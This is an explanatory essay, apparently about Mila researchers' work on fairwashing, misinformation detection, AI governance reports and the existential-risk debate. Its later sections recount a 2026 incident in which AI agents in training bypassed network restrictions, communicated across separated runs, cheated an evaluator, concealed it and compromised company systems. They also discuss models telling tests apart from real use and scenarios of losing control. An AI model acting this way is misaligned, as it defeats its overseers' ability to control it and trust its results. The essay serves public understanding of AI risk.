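An explanation can agree with the model on most cases and still show a smaller gap, because what matters is where the disagreements fall. Take 100 applicants from each group and two explanations that each match the lender's model on 90% of cases:

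| | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Explanation with evenly spread errors | 58 | 42 | 0.16 |
| Explanation with one-sided errors | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |

The two explanations have the same fidelity but make different errors. The first wrongly reverses one in ten approvals and one in ten rejections. The second turns ten approvals in group 0 into rejections and ten rejections in group 1 into approvals, and makes no other errors.

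Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that such explanations are easy to find on real data. They used 32,561 records from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000, and 6,167 records of offenders in Florida to predict who would reoffend. For both tasks, they produced simple rule lists that closely matched an unfair model but looked considerably fairer. They did this for the model as a whole and for single decisions. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that a misleading explanation made for one set of people can also work for new cases and other models, which makes it harder to catch.

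The table also shows that an honest explanation understates the gap, so a smaller gap does not prove dishonesty. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), co-authored by Aïvodji, proved that this understatement is generally unavoidable. If the explanation has the same error rates in both groups, its gap is the model's gap multiplied by T − F, where T is the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also approves and F is the share of the model's rejections that it approves. In the example, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16.

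Their detection method compares the errors across groups instead. In the honest case, T and F are the same for both groups. In the one-sided case, T is 0.83 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, while F is 0 for group 0 and 0.17 for group 1. The method measures such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two patterns match. Across three datasets and four kinds of complex model, the divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between honest and fairwashed explanations. The auditor needs only the decisions of both models on the complainants' cases, so companies can keep their models secret.

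Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried to beat their own detector. A dishonest company that knew about it could escape detection only with explanations whose gap was above 0.10. They count that as a failed deception, which seems a little optimistic, since an explanation with a gap of 0.11 would still hide nearly half of the lender's 0.20 gap.

A company can also cheat in ways that this comparison would miss. It might give the auditor different decisions than it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the company's answers against a second, trusted source. Because that source is imperfect, the auditor has to work out how many mismatches honest error would produce. The company might also hand over a carefully chosen sample of cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests for detecting this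 and describes auditing as an arms race between faking compliance and detecting it.

Golnoosh Farnadi's group at McGill looks for problems in training data. She co-authored *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2025 audit of the "helpful and harmless" dataset, a collection of human preferences for training chatbots. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a larger audit of when models refuse, cites the 2025 audit. Mila also lists a 2026 paper of hers on how prompting a model to reason step by step affects gender bias.

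The fairwashing studies show that the deception is possible and sometimes detectable. They used standard research datasets, so they do not estimate how often real companies do it. The parity gap is also a limited measure, because approval rates of 60% for one group and 40% for another could reflect discrimination by the lender, differences in applicants' finances, or both.

### Language models as judges of misinformation

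Reihaneh Rabbany, a computer scientist at McGill, and Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, have studied whether language models can help people identify false claims. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza et al., 2023), which they co-authored, found that GPT-4 beat earlier methods in several settings and languages. GPT-4 also failed in different ways from RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, so combining the two might produce a better tool.

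The more lasting contribution may be the dataset, LIAR-New, which pairs English and French versions of each claim and labels whether the claim contains enough context to judge. For example, "She voted against the bill" can't be judged without knowing who she is and which bill it was. A system that returns a verdict on such a claim is guessing, and ordinary accuracy scores count a lucky guess as correct. The labels let researchers check whether a model withholds a verdict when context is missing. Rabbany and Godbout later advised the project *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024).

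Despite GPT-4's early success, not every language model could reliably detect misinformation from memory. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) tested a Llama model on 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines by asking whether each contained misinformation. From memory, the model flagged 53.26% of the false headlines and correctly cleared 68.6% of the true ones. With access to outside information, the system caught 99.76% of the false headlines.

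Without retrieval, the model would make a poor filter. In a feed of 1,000 headlines of which 100 are false, it would flag about 53 false headlines and 283 true ones, so roughly five in six warnings would be wrong. Retrieval helps, but a high catch rate is not enough, since a system that flagged everything would catch 100% of false headlines. When most of what people read is true, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

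None of these tests measures how a model's output affects readers. A model can label claims accurately while its warnings fail to change what people believe or share, or make them distrust true reports as well. Researchers could study this cheaply by simulating a social network in which language models play the users, but the results would be of little use unless those users behaved like real people. Rabbany and Godbout co-wrote a 2026 position paper calling on researchers to close this "validation gap" in such simulations.

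## Expert reports, governance work and public argument about AI risk

Governments deciding how to regulate AI need to know what the findings about individual models mean when taken together. Several Mila professors work on this by reviewing other people's research, developing law and safety engineering, or arguing in public. They mostly agree that AI needs regulation, but they disagree about how much of that regulation should aim to prevent human extinction.

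### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chairs the review, and its first edition came out in January 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers research from before December 2025.

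A team of more than 30 people wrote the report and had full control over the text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies commented on drafts, as did AJung Moon and Siva Reddy of McGill. Mila and the UK's AI Security Institute share the secretariat.

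The main findings included these:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
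- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- AI had no visible effect on overall employment, though there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

Bengio and his co-authors described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that systems at the time were not capable of this. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes their conclusion about capabilities less reassuring, because developers measure capabilities largely by testing.

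Some of the figures were out of date within months. Leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) had already given this problem as the reason for updating the 2025 edition early. In November 2025, a second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as before. The 2026 edition predates the year's most serious incidents and seems to have had no such update.

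A review like this can establish which studies exist, how strong they are and where experts disagree, but it cannot make weak evidence stronger. The report acknowledges that the evidence on risks from future systems consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. If a hundred experts have read the same studies, their opinions are not a hundred independent observations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition addressed, but their omission doesn't imply that they matter less.

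### The UN panel

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel has a broader scope than the Safety Report, including the opportunities and social effects of all non-military AI.

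The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it in July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from 37 countries had to agree on every finding. Requiring consensus removes the most alarming claims, but it can also remove reassuring ones that some members dispute, so the report does not necessarily understate the risks. Ressa also said that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

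The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief on a single subject was the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It dealt with an incident at OpenAI in which no human directed the AI agents' individual steps. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The brief recounts that they also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

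The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws two lessons. The immediate one concerns safeguards that are falling behind AI's capabilities and neglect of basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control and adds that this uncertainty is not evidence of safety.

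Under the brief's definition, people have lost control of an AI system if they have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. This definition is much easier to meet than the Safety Report's. People did stop the agents at OpenAI, so the incident was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, but it comes close to one in the brief's. Bengio can only mean the brief's sense when he writes of "the recent loss of control over AI agents".

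His two roles are also easy to confuse. At the July launch he said that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. On 23 September, two days after the brief appeared, he asked the UN Security Council for licensing and compulsory insurance and called the dangers "real and imminent". He is entitled to say this as an individual, but the panel did not find that catastrophe was imminent. Governments that distrust his proposals may distrust the panel too.

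### Safety engineering and law

Qinghua Lu, another member of the UN panel, responded to the incident by calling for "system-level assurance", which covers both the AI and everything around it. Moon's RAISE lab at McGill studies the same problem, mainly in robots. Even if a robot's vision software passes every test on its own, the robot can still hurt someone because of a delay in its brakes or a confusing control panel.

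System-Theoretic Process Analysis is an established method for finding such problems. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. For a hospital delivery robot, the analysis of a single "stop" command would include the nurse who has to reach the button. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani, Moon and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about applying this and a related method to machine learning. They concluded that the methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace of work. Rismani, who is at Mila, later became a core writer of the 2026 Safety Report.

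Catherine Régis works on the legal side and has a background in health law, which has long dealt with consent, liability and the approval of risky products. With Golnoosh Farnadi, Benjamin Prud'homme and others, she edited *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), a collection from Mila and UNESCO about subjects that AI policy tends to neglect. This work matters to the argument about extinction because most proposals for controlling advanced AI, including Bengio's, borrow from medicine and aviation. Those fields can usually define a safe product and test for it, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose agent.

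### How Bengio changed his mind

For most of his career, Bengio did not work on catastrophic risk. In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning". ChatGPT, released in late 2022, convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and then a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

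Bengio's account of the danger has since become more specific. In September 2026, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributed the year's incidents to the training methods that he and his co-authors had blamed for flattery and self-preservation in 2025. He argues that these methods also give agents with overlapping goals a reason to work together. He adds that the misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, because a larger model, trained for longer, is better at finding ways to get what its training rewarded.

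Bengio presents these as hypotheses. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This fits his account well and self-preservation less well, since the agents were apparently after information about a test. A better check would be to change the training and see whether the behaviour declines.

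In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio proposed requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also asked for licences, liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international safeguards at the same meeting.

In the October letter, Bengio notes how similar their speeches were to his but concludes that their companies' actions did not match what they said. He does not expect governments to regulate in time, so he asks employees who put safety first to leave, though he concedes that they have far more information and resources in their current jobs. He also uses the letter to recruit, saying that LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you".

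Whether leaving would make AI safer depends on who replaces these employees and on what they would have prevented by staying. The letter gives no evidence about either. Much of what outsiders know about the incident comes from the companies' disclosures, and such disclosures depend on employees who notice problems and insist on reporting them. But researchers who stay may also lend a company credibility without changing what it does.

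Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger share much of Bengio's concern and co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that he led. It argues that companies are building autonomous systems much faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications deal with safety. It asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and related problems.

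### Krueger's case for stopping

Krueger's most distinctive argument is that humans could permanently lose control even if no AI system schemes or escapes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with lead author Jan Kulveit and four others, starts from the observation that societies look after people partly because they need them: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, organisations that keep relying on people will lose to competitors that do not. The people who lose economic influence then also lose some of their power to change the rules. Each step towards losing control can look sensible and lawful.

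Governments that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since they often depend less on their citizens' consent. But people could still own the companies, vote and tax the profits, and Kulveit and colleagues have to show that competition would weaken all these protections at once. Their argument is conceptual, and the employment evidence in the 2026 Safety Report shows at most the beginning of the process, in a few occupations. Two of Krueger's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in that report's writing group.

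In August 2026, Krueger spoke to Democracy Now! as founder of the nonprofit Evitable. He said in *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that the recent incidents were what people should expect from the way companies build AI. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said.

The following month Amodei proposed that companies slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Krueger welcomed the proposal but called instead for an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time' if AI slowdown doesn't go far enough*).

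An indefinite moratorium is closer to Bengio's position than it sounds. His licensing rule would also stop frontier development if developers had to prove that a system was safe before training it and nobody knew how. But under his rule, a developer with a convincing safety case could go ahead, and he hopes that LawZero will produce one. An indefinite moratorium has no such condition for ending the ban, and depending on its wording, it could apply to LawZero's own system.

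### The 2023 case against making extinction a priority

In 2023, three Mila professors, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, argued against this emphasis in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They accepted that extinction by a superintelligent AI was possible and supported some research on it, but argued that it was too unlikely to rank among the world's priorities alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

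They argued from biology that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. In their view, AI did none of these things to people and depended on them for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity. To do without people, AI would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. They argued that building these would take a long time, with many visible checkpoints at which people could intervene.

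They also argued that treating extinction as a priority would take effort away from work on surveillance, biased models, manipulation and lost jobs, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can study only so many problems. They compared the opposite view to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation should outweigh every earthly concern. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it the most important problem in the world, and discussing probabilities becomes pointless.

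In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that the comparison with Pascal's wager fails because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny and the case for caution does not need infinite losses. This is a good reply, but the two sides still disagree about the probability, which neither can measure.

### The essay's premises after the events of 2026

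The claim that AI depends on people remains accurate. The agents at OpenAI ran on computers that people built and powered, and AI's growing role in software does not by itself automate mining. Speaking of the longer term, Bengio told AFP in *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) that AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world.

The inference Richards and his co-authors drew from this dependence looks weaker. The agents depended on the company that ran them but still compromised parts of its systems, so dependence evidently does not guarantee careful treatment. A more capable system might plan further ahead than these agents, which were far from superintelligent, but it might also need only a few people, or need them only for a while. Krueger goes further, accepting that people's usefulness protects them today and asking what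 happens as it declines.

The checkpoints depend on people noticing a danger and then acting on it. The essay's checkpoints were mostly physical, and a fully automated supply chain would still be hard to hide. Warning signs are less dependable in software, where agents concealed their conduct for months in the incident. Yet people did discover it, and it quickly reached the Security Council.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Britain promised to seek global safety standards through the G20. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance. The United States, the world's most important AI power, had therefore heard the warning but rejected the kind of response that Bengio wanted.

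AI is also speeding up AI research, which shortens the time between checkpoints. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help. Richards and colleagues had argued that planning for distant AI developments was impractical because uncertainty grows quickly with time. Faster progress brings some of those developments closer, but it is much weaker evidence about robotics, which they expected to lag behind software.

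The incident does not settle the argument about attention, but it makes the distinction between present harms and loss of control, on which that argument relies, less clear. Autonomous agents breaking into a company are both a present cybersecurity problem, which the essay wanted governments to address, and evidence about loss of control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about extinction did not make participants less worried about present harms. The experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research budgets, which are more limited than people's capacity for worry.

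Some of Bengio's proposals, such as incident reports and liability insurance, would serve both sides because they would help with biased or defective systems as well as dangerous ones. Licensing is harder to reconcile with both sides' concerns. Richards and colleagues warned that rules against rogue AI might restrict open-source models and so make AI less transparent and its market less competitive. Mila now has federal backing to develop open-source AI, so such restrictions could affect its own researchers. The effect of licensing would depend largely on how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence, and Bengio did not give a threshold in his speech.
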